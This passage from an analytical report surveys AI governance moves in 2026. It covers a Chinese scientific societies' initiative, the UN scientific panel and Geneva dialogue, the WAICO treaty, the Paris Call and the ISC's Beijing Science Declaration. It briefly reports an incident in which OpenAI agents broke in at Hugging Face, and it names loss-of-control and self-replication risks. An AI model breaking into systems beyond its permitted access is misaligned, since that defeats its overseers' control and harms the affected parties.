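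In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group offers a more convincing explanation that allows for both motives. She argues that when Chinese models lagged, decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that these models are close to the frontier, the danger is nearer, and China also gains from looking responsible to foreign customers. Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders use "loss of control" in the same sense as the international AI safety community, and notes that a Party journal had just discussed human control in terms of preserving human judgement. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks that the leadership has raised the subject but hasn't made up its mind.

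The initiative is weak evidence for either side. The societies gave up nothing by naming self-replication, especially since the official framework had done so 19 months earlier. Rules that restrict Chinese companies are better evidence because they require a sacrifice. The April ethics measures and the May guidelines on agents are a modest start. *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, a LessWrong forum post, proposes a higher standard of binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2026 China was preparing safety standards that would run from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, but there was no timetable.

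## The call for a United Nations AI body and what governments built in 2026

Only one of the societies' requests would require governments to create a new institution. Under the heading on exchange, they ask to "advance the process" of setting up an international AI institution within the UN framework. No such institution existed by early December 2026, but governments had started two UN forums for study and discussion, and 38 countries had joined a Chinese-led organisation outside the UN.

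### From "discussions" to "advance the process"

In 2023 the Chinese government supported discussions of such a body but did not commit to creating one. The societies go further by treating the need for an institution as settled and asking for progress towards it.

In practice the step is small, because the societies have no vote at the UN and do not describe the institution's powers. By April 2026 the government had also shifted to backing the UN panel and dialogue and putting its diplomatic effort into WAICO. The societies were therefore repeating the most ambitious part of a policy that the government was pursuing by other means.

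### What an international AI body could do

"An international AI institution" could mean several very different things. Older international organisations show what the main options would involve.

| Function | Existing model | How the model works | Support in the initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Scientists review published research, and governments approve the summary | Strong: governance should rest on research and evidence |
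| Standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Member states adopt common technical standards and apply them at home | Some: work on ethical norms and mutual recognition of standards |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | None |
| Development aid | UN Development Programme | Donors pay for advice, training and equipment in poorer countries | Indirect: joint training and shared platforms, under another heading |

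The sentence about the UN is next to the passages on evidence and standards, so the societies most likely had in mind a body that assesses the science and helps countries agree on technical rules. Such a body would also give scientific societies the largest role.

The initiative notably leaves out inspection. The societies want AI to remain under human control, but outsiders could confirm that only with access to the data centres and models. Inspectors would have to visit Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, and nothing in the initiative suggests that the societies were asking for that.

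The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI had also been cautious in its 2024 report. It recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a network and a fund for capacity building, and a small office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an agency with verification and enforcement powers, though it accepted that governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

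### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly acted on the first two of those recommendations in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

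Their job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and report once a year, without telling governments which policies to adopt. They can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects, as they did in September on the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The panel has no laboratory and no right to see a company's unreleased models, so it has no way to find out about a dangerous result that a developer keeps to itself.

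Its members wrote their first report in three months and presented it in Geneva in July, Xinhua reported. Yao and colleagues expect a more detailed report in 2027. Song Haitao, a member who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at the meeting about management, governance and reliability. He said that most developing countries lack the means to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety or help write standards, because a few countries have most of the infrastructure and the leading models. In his view, AI agents have widened this gap, while poorer countries can adapt open-source models to local needs.

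Song also praised China's work on capacity building through the UN. Xinhua had an obvious interest in reporting this, so it is unclear how much weight he gave it. But the panel's authority depends on governments believing that its members do not speak for their own countries, and American officials were already sceptical of the panel.

### The Geneva dialogue

The panel's report was the main reference for the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups took part, according to *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026), a newsletter from CUTS International, which works on trade and consumer policy. CUTS International saw a growing consensus that AI's rapid development calls for closer cooperation and stronger safeguards.

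At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and for access to AI for the billions of people who have none. He wanted any future agreement to put safety first, especially children's safety. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, focused on deepfakes, which she said overwhelmingly sexualise women and girls. Many speakers wanted to move from discussing abstract ethics to putting rules into practice, according to Xinhua.

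The General Assembly designed the dialogue for discussion, so it was not going to produce binding rules. Xinhua's account of the meeting lists appeals and shared concerns but no new obligations for governments or companies. The dialogue's main value is that every UN member can attend, including the 118 countries that were not part of any of the seven earlier initiatives. The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

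Before the Geneva meeting, Thibault Camelli and Joris de Mooij of New York University tried to give it a more practical purpose. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they argue that the UN must lead on the subject, and they devote much of the paper to choosing an agenda and a format that could produce action, since inclusiveness alone would not keep busy governments interested for long.

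### The chair's statement from Shanghai

Ten days after the Geneva dialogue closed, China hosted the 2026 World AI Conference. In the chair's statement, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), the Chinese hosts say that official representatives and other guests from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended. Its 15 points cover subjects including open-source software, energy, jobs, AI agents and trade.

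In point 11, the chair supports the UN's central role in global governance, worries that AI governance is fragmented, and backs both the scientific panel and the dialogue. In other points, the chair calls for carrying out the 2024 resolution on capacity building, for international trade rules on AI, and for countries to recognise one another's standards. The chair also wants crisis and emergency mechanisms to deal with terrorists and organised criminals who misuse AI.

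China's hosts supported the two existing UN forums and pointed to WAICO for anything more permanent, without calling for a new UN institution. Officials had taken the same position a month earlier, when the government launched a white paper on global governance. Science and Technology Daily's *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理* (2026) reports that Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of China's planning agency, said China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, and that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China was speeding up its preparations for WAICO.

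A chair's statement is not binding, and this one is poor evidence of what the participants thought. Xinhua had published the full text by the early afternoon of 17 July, the first day of the four-day conference, so it cannot be a summary of the debate. The hosts must have written it in advance, perhaps after consulting some of the governments.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai on 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, with Guterres present. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and reports that ten African countries also signed.

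Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of the month, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight brought the total from 29 to 37. In November the Chinese foreign ministry referred to 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. Either another country had signed by then or the original 29 did not include China. The ministry's wording in July does not make clear whether China was counted.

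The thirty-eight countries make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. None of those named belongs to the G7, but the group extends beyond China's political allies. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that cultivate ties with both the United States and China, and Vietnam has a long-running territorial dispute with China.

#### Aims and structure

The members' stated goal is international cooperation that develops AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technology and services among the objectives. According to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, a Council will make decisions and may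 admit observers, and a Secretariat will carry out the decisions. SESEC compares WAICO to the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the OECD, but says WAICO's main audience is developing countries.

The announcements do not make clear who is in charge. The foreign ministry's notice leaves out how the Council votes, who pays, and how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. If the Council decides by consensus, any member can block China's proposals. If China pays for most of the work, it will have considerable influence under any voting rule.

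In an opinion piece for Science and Technology Daily, Mao (2026) writes that WAICO will give priority to capacity building and provide an institutional channel for Chinese technology to reach developing countries. Xi's main promises in July were separate from WAICO. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up AI application centres with six regional groups including the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system, according to China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026).

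#### Signature, ratification and start of work

China Today also wrote that WAICO was "officially established on July 16", and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) treats it as already created. Both are premature, because signing a treaty normally shows that a government intends to join, and the treaty takes effect only after enough governments have approved it under their own procedures.

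China completed its procedure on 6 November, when the standing committee of its legislature approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, its foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so and would push for the organisation to start operating. On 18 November the Russian government accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). China probably receives the notice because it keeps the treaty and counts the approvals. In November WAICO had a headquarters city and a list of founders but was still being set up.

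#### Is WAICO part of the UN framework?

WAICO is not a UN body. The foreign ministry calls it an "independent" intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, as many organisations outside the UN do. The General Assembly did not create WAICO and does not elect its Council or approve its budget, and only the countries that join it will have a say.

Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 government initiative. His support gave WAICO political approval but no legal tie to the UN. It could acquire one later by signing an agreement with the UN. The World Health Organization and other specialised agencies, which are also independent bodies with their own treaties, became part of the UN system this way. In the July statement, the chair promises only that WAICO will keep in touch with other international organisations and explore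 suitable forms of cooperation.

The founding of WAICO therefore did not fulfil the societies' request. If anything, it makes a UN institution less urgent for China, which now has its own body to host. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI, which is a larger role than complementing the UN.

No known source shows that the societies influenced any of the steps governments took in 2026, and the chair's statement does not mention their text. Most of the steps were under way long before April 2026. Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue a month later.

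### The United States' objection

The US government opposes any UN governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He repeated the point at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back the benefits of AI, and that countries should keep their independence and work with partners who share their values.

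That month the United States also voted against appointing the 40 members of the scientific panel, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported, and only Paraguay voted with the United States. The vote did not oblige any American company to cooperate with the panel.

In September, the United States agreed with China on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement shows that Washington will talk to a rival about specific dangers, but it wants to do so directly, without giving a universal organisation any authority over American technology.

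### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

On 9 November 2026, the day China's foreign ministry invited more countries to join WAICO, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026). They promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

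The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. With only six governments, the Paris Call is much smaller than WAICO, but unlike WAICO, it was signed by companies that build some of the most capable models. The promise to share alerts is more specific than anything in the societies' initiative.

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026). His call came closer than any other event of 2026 to what the societies had asked for, and it included the oversight and deadline that their text lacked. But a Secretary-General cannot compel governments to act, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them to meet the deadline. The New York dialogue in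 May, about halfway to the deadline, would be a natural time to see whether they have started.

### The case for a universal body

The simplest argument for a UN body is that AI affects people everywhere, so they should all have a say in it. In Shanghai, Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Mao makes a similar case for WAICO, but the argument supports the UN better because four fifths of the world's countries do not currently belong to WAICO.

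There are also practical reasons for common rules. Yao and colleagues point out that a company can train its models where the rules are lax and process its users' data where privacy protection is weak. Governments may then lower their standards to keep investment. Separate national rules are also expensive for companies. The researchers cite a forecast by the market research firm IDC that differing laws will force about 70% of multinational companies to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions by 2028. Common minimum rules would reduce both problems, but only if the countries with the largest AI industries adopted them.

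### The case against, and some replies

One criticism of the UN route is that it is slow. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014 without agreeing on a binding text. Yao and colleagues blame the consensus rule, which lets a few countries block everyone else. The group of government experts on these weapons was due to hold its final session in September 2026, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a survey by DENIC, Germany's internet domain registry.

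AI advances much faster than that. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows roughly tenfold between the UN panel's annual reports. The panel can partly make up for this with its shorter briefs, such as the one on the Hugging Face break-in, which it published about two months after the event. A treaty would be far harder to keep up to date, unless governments let a technical body revise the details without renegotiating the whole text.

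A second objection is that the panel and the dialogue are limited to advice and discussion, so a company or government that dislikes their conclusions can ignore them. Supporters can fairly answer that shared evidence is useful even without enforcement, because governments that disagree about remedies may still agree on what happened. Climate policy is a mixed precedent. Regular scientific assessments helped build agreement that the problem was real, but emissions kept rising for decades. If AI poses dangers that could become irreversible within a few years, advice alone would probably be too weak.

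Rival blocs are the hardest problem. The UN, WAICO, the OECD's partnership and the Paris Call all now claim some part of AI governance, and WAICO could become the voting bloc at the UN that Basu expects. Brazil and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the OECD's partnership. Countries in both could carry proposals between them, if each side lets them.

Maxime Stauffer, who heads a Swiss institute that advises diplomats on long-term risks, still favours the multilateral route. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Perspectives丨Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (2026), he lists its main obstacles as geopolitics, disagreement over how to govern AI and weak capacity building, and suggests using development aid budgets to help with capacity building.

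Yao and colleagues are less hopeful about a single global framework. They recommend lowering expectations and first agreeing on mutual restraint in areas where harm crosses borders, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the misuse of models. They still want the UN at the centre, but drawing on existing agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union. They also suggest that even rivals cooperate on data formats and tests. This plan is more modest than the new institution the societies propose, and more likely to work while the United States rejects UN governance outright. Inspecting frontier models would require both the United States and China to accept foreign inspectors, since most of the companies that build those models are American or Chinese.

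## What scientific bodies did after April 2026

The initiative is addressed mainly to scientific societies, so its signatories could have started on it without waiting for any government. None of the 16 is known to have a programme for carrying it out. Most of the publicly visible activity came from CAST, which helped organise a UN meeting in May and a large conference of the International Science Council (ISC) in Beijing in October.

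### Reception

The first response came from the science educators' association, which is part of CAST's system. It reprinted the initiative the same day, with a note that asked teachers to respect ethical and safety limits and stressed the proper use of AI in education. The initiative doesn't mention schools, so the association had adapted it for its members, but it announced no course, guideline or teaching material.

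The initiative got a few short notices abroad. Digital Watch and CADE, which both follow digital policy, summarised it but included no comment from a scientific body outside China. No endorsement by a foreign academy or learned society has turned up. This is unsurprising, because the signatories gave foreigners no way to sign, and a foreign society would also have had to accept a preamble praising Chinese government policy.

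### The UN meeting of 5 May

On 5 May, three weeks after the initiative, CAST took part in a meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at UN headquarters in New York. The Chinese and Zambian ambassadors chaired the meeting, which was about help for poorer countries. *China calls for stronger intl cooperation on AI* (Zhang, 2026) gives the theme as "AI Empowering Engineering Capacity-Building". More than 120 representatives of over 50 countries and international organisations attended, according to CAST's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026), and CAST's international department supported the organisers.

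Luo Hui, a member of CAST's Party group, told the meeting that it was time to move from "framework consensus" to "sector-specific deep dives". Three CAST experts spoke about AI in engineering, deep-space computing and disaster prevention, and presented Chinese projects meant to benefit developing countries. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, said that China produces about 60% of the world's AI patents and that its open-source communities support more than 20 million developers. These figures indicate the size of China's AI sector but don't measure how much other countries gain from it.

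In the initiative, the societies proposed joint research, joint training and shared platforms for developing countries. CAST's account of the New York meeting doesn't mention the initiative, any new project of this kind, or any funding or deadline. The meeting is better understood as part of the diplomacy that followed China's 2024 UN resolution, with CAST supplying the experts.

### The International Science Council in Beijing

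The October conference was much larger. The International Science Council (ISC) has about 250 member organisations, according to its *The Muscat Declaration on Global Science* (2025). They include international scientific unions, academies and research councils, as well as government agencies and ministries. The full membership meets every four years, with a midterm meeting in between. At the ISC's 2025 assembly in Oman, CAST won the right to host the 2026 midterm meeting, Xinhua reported.

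The event began with the Beijing Science Dialogue, held from 19 to 21 October and open to people from outside the ISC, and ended with the formal members' meeting on 22 and 23 October. CCTV News' *《北京科学宣言》发布 形成面向2030年后全球科学发展共同主张* (2026) reported more than 1,230 participants from 88 countries and regions. The ISC hosted the event and organised it with four Chinese bodies: CAST, the Beijing city government, and the national academies for the natural and the social sciences. According to China Science Daily, CAST treated it as the main event of its annual month of international cooperation.

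In his opening speech at the International Science Council (ISC) meeting, CAST's new president, Wang Guangqian, called for responsible AI, sound rules on research ethics and a narrower digital divide, Beijing Daily reported. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, promised to help build a governance system for AI and to support more international scientific organisations that settle in the city. On the third day Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top leaders, received the foreign guests. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026) reports that ISC president Peter Gluckman and other foreign speakers praised China's scientific achievements and supported open cooperation.

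Some of the Dialogue resembled what the societies had asked for in April. National societies and international bodies in the same fields jointly ran ten satellite meetings, each lasting a day or less, on subjects from space science to new energy, according to Beijing Youth Daily. Huang Shimeng, a livestock researcher at China Agricultural University, told Beijing Daily that he had come mainly for the satellite meeting on AI, because his field now depends on AI for breeding and nutrition research. The Dialogue's organisers also launched an open-source platform for using AI in research.

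### How the Beijing Science Declaration came about

The organisers released the Beijing Science Declaration at the closing ceremony on the evening of 21 October. CCTV News reported, probably by mistake, that it was released at the opening on 19 October. Zhu Yongguan, the ISC's vice-president for membership, only introduced the declaration at the opening, and Beijing Youth Daily still described it as forthcoming the next morning.

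But if Zhu could describe the main points on the first day, the drafters must have settled most of the substance before the Dialogue began. They had had plenty of time, since the International Science Council's *ISC Midterm Meeting/Beijing Science Dialogue* (2025), a November 2025 call for members' suggestions, already listed a closing ceremony "with Beijing Declaration". The societies published their initiative five months later, so the idea of a declaration did not come from them.

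It is less clear who wrote the declaration. Scientists, heads of scientific organisations, policymakers and others from around the world produced it through discussion, according to China News Service's *《北京科学宣言》发布* (2026). Zuo, who runs the Chinese office of an ocean research project, took part in a consultation on the draft, according to Zuo's *《北京科学宣言》——新的开始，新的长征* (2026). The declaration opens in the name of "scientists from around the world", heads of scientific organisations, government representatives, youth networks and others. Chinese press reports name no individual signatories and mention no vote. The ISC's formal members' meeting began only the next day, so it is safest to treat the text as a declaration of the Dialogue, not a resolution of the ISC's members.

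The organisers released it in Chinese and English. No copy from the ISC itself has turned up, and the Chinese press summarises most of the 18 commitments very briefly. China News Service is much fuller on the five about AI:

1. Researchers should agree on common norms for using AI in science, adapted to each discipline. These should set clear limits, keep results authentic, reproducible and traceable, and give contributors proper credit.
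2. AI in research should serve human wellbeing, sustainable development and the public interest, without deepening global divisions or creating new digital divides.
3. Society should treat the responsible use of AI in producing knowledge as a central issue. Common rules should make AI safe, fair, transparent, explainable and accountable, and prevent its misuse.
4. AI governance should rest on scientific evidence, involve social scientists from the start, and consider psychological, cultural and environmental effects as well as technical ones.
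5. Countries should cooperate more on AI through capacity building, training and shared knowledge.

The first point is the most practical, and the ISC had already started on it. In December 2025 it was surveying researchers for a global standard for disclosing AI use in research, according to TENK's *Respond to a survey on a reporting standard for research use* (2025), a notice from Finland's research integrity board. If the ISC finishes the standard, anyone will be able to check which journals apply it, while the other four points would be much harder to check.

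### How the declaration compares with the initiative

| Subject | Initiative, April 2026 | Beijing Science Declaration, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Research and facts should support AI governance | The same, with social scientists involved from the start |
| Research integrity | Stricter ethical checks in publishing; traceable results | Common norms for AI in each discipline; reproducible and traceable results |
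| Poorer countries | Joint research and training, shared platforms | Capacity building; a share in leading data analysis and owning the results |
| Dangerous AI | Human control; loss of control, self-replication, autonomous escape | Safe and accountable AI; protection against misuse |
| Hegemony, academic barriers, "small circles" | Opposed | Not reported |
| A UN body for AI | Advance its creation | Not reported |
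| "Community with a shared future for mankind" | In the last sentence | In the closing passage of the Chinese version |

The two texts overlap most on evidence, research integrity and help for poorer countries. The declaration is firmer and more specific than the initiative about that help. Zuo reports that the declaration calls for developing regions to jointly lead the analysis and own a share of the intellectual property, rather than merely being places where others collect data. A researcher in Kenya or Laos could use that when negotiating a contract with a richer partner.

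The sharper political language seems to have disappeared. No press account includes the phrases "technological hegemony" or "small circles". They could still be in one of the 13 other commitments, most likely under the heading on an open and cooperative scientific system, but Chinese reporters would have had strong reason to quote them. Zhan Zhao, a commentator for the state-run Guangming Online, called the declaration a "strong response" to countries that politicise science and cut up research networks, but quoted no line from it that makes this accusation. Presumably foreign participants would not have endorsed phrases aimed at the United States, so Zhan had to add the complaint for Chinese readers.

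The declaration probably omits loss of control too, since China News Service appears to give its five AI points almost in full. The most likely reason is that the declaration is mostly about AI as a research tool, whereas the initiative covers AI in general. The declaration recognises AI's risks to research integrity, reliable knowledge, public trust and the environment, and complains that global debates on AI largely overlook its effects on researchers.

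The absence of the UN body is more significant, because the organisers planned to send the declaration to the UN through the ISC, hoping to influence the global agenda that will follow the UN's development goals for 2030. The societies' most ambitious request therefore found no visible support at the largest international scientific meeting that CAST helped to run that year. The diplomatic phrase about a shared future remained, at least in Chinese.

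### Two statements by other groups

AIR Net, a research network that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chair, issued *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* in November 2025. The statement overlaps with the initiative but, unlike the initiative, includes a role for companies. AIR Net asks researchers to anticipate and report ethical risks and to work with government and industry to reduce them. It doesn't accuse any country or ask for a UN institution, and it describes risks only in general terms.

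AIR Net is more international than the 16 societies, but 22 of its 30 expert members work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. The others include people from Germany, Brazil, Russia and Turkey. The network belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations for the countries of the Belt and Road programme.

Zeng also signed a very different text, a declaration by The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other retired leaders. They published it on 27 March 2026, the day NeurIPS apologised. Its 11 outside signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the journalist Maria Ressa. The 16 signatories directly tell governments to regulate AI urgently. They reject the arguments that the technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety.

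They are also much more willing to name harms. They write that armed forces have put commercial AI into weapons too early and that these systems have already led to breaches of international law. They say AI has aided mass surveillance and eroded civil liberties, and they warn about data centres' use of electricity and water. They call the UN's role indispensable but propose no new body for it. The April initiative leaves out military AI, surveillance and civil liberties.

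Zeng was the only signatory from a Chinese institution, so his signature is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think. But it does show that a prominent researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences could sign criticism that none of the 16 societies had made.

### Can scientists keep talking when governments do not?

In Beijing, Robbert Dijkgraaf, the ISC's president-elect, said that science can keep dialogue open while cooperation between governments is under strain. The Nobel laureate Brian Schmidt argued that there is still wide scope for cooperation in most non-military research, and that this builds trust for future crises. In Science and Technology Daily, Dai Xiaopei gives historical examples: around the end of the First World War, British astronomers tested the theory of Einstein, who worked in an enemy country; American and Soviet scientists cooperated in space; and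 Chinese and Australian astronomers began working together in 1963.

In all of these cases, scientists shared research. In AI governance, they would also have to recommend limits on their own country's companies and perhaps its armed forces. A better precedent is the UN's climate panel. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites it along with the first international report on the safety of advanced AI, which had contributors from 30 countries, including China. Chatham House argues that scientists are more comfortable than politicians with admitting uncertainty and having others check their claims, but warns that scientific meetings are not free of political influence and that politicians can use "independent" experts for their own ends.

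The events of 2026 only partly fit the hopeful view. Governments kept talking about AI all year, at the UN and between Washington and Beijing, while a scientific channel partly closed in March with the NeurIPS boycott. A few months later, the Beijing meeting brought together scientists from many countries. But the press accounts mention no delegation from an American academy, and the exchange between American and Chinese scientists matters most for advanced AI.

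The main objection is that a body like CAST speaks for its state. Critics can point to the Chinese committee for the ISC, which at its May meeting spoke of the need to "seize the strategic initiative" in improving global scientific governance and to train more experts to serve in international organisations, according to CAST. A CAST newsletter on international cooperation opens with Xi Jinping's messages on openness in science. Some people also hold overlapping roles. Zhu Yongguan, who introduced the declaration as an officer of the ISC, is president of its Chinese committee. Song Haitao was one of CAST's three experts in New York in May, then spoke in Geneva in July as a member of the UN scientific panel, whose members are supposed to act in a personal capacity.

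The dialogue still has some value. State involvement is normal in the ISC, which has ministries among its members and held its 2025 dialogue in Muscat jointly with an Omani ministry. A body close to its government can also carry proposals to officials who would ignore an individual professor. The more international text seems to lack the phrases aimed at Washington, which suggests that foreign partners had some influence on the wording. The compromise also left little in the text about the most dangerous kinds of AI.

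Scientists who sign as individuals have gone further on that subject. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, and Chinese and Western participants signed a declaration at the fifth session, in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* mentions the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. The declaration is the best evidence that scientists from rival countries can agree on more than general principles. But they signed only for themselves and cannot bind laboratories or journals. CAST, by contrast, could tell its member societies to adopt the ISC's disclosure standard in their journals once it is ready.
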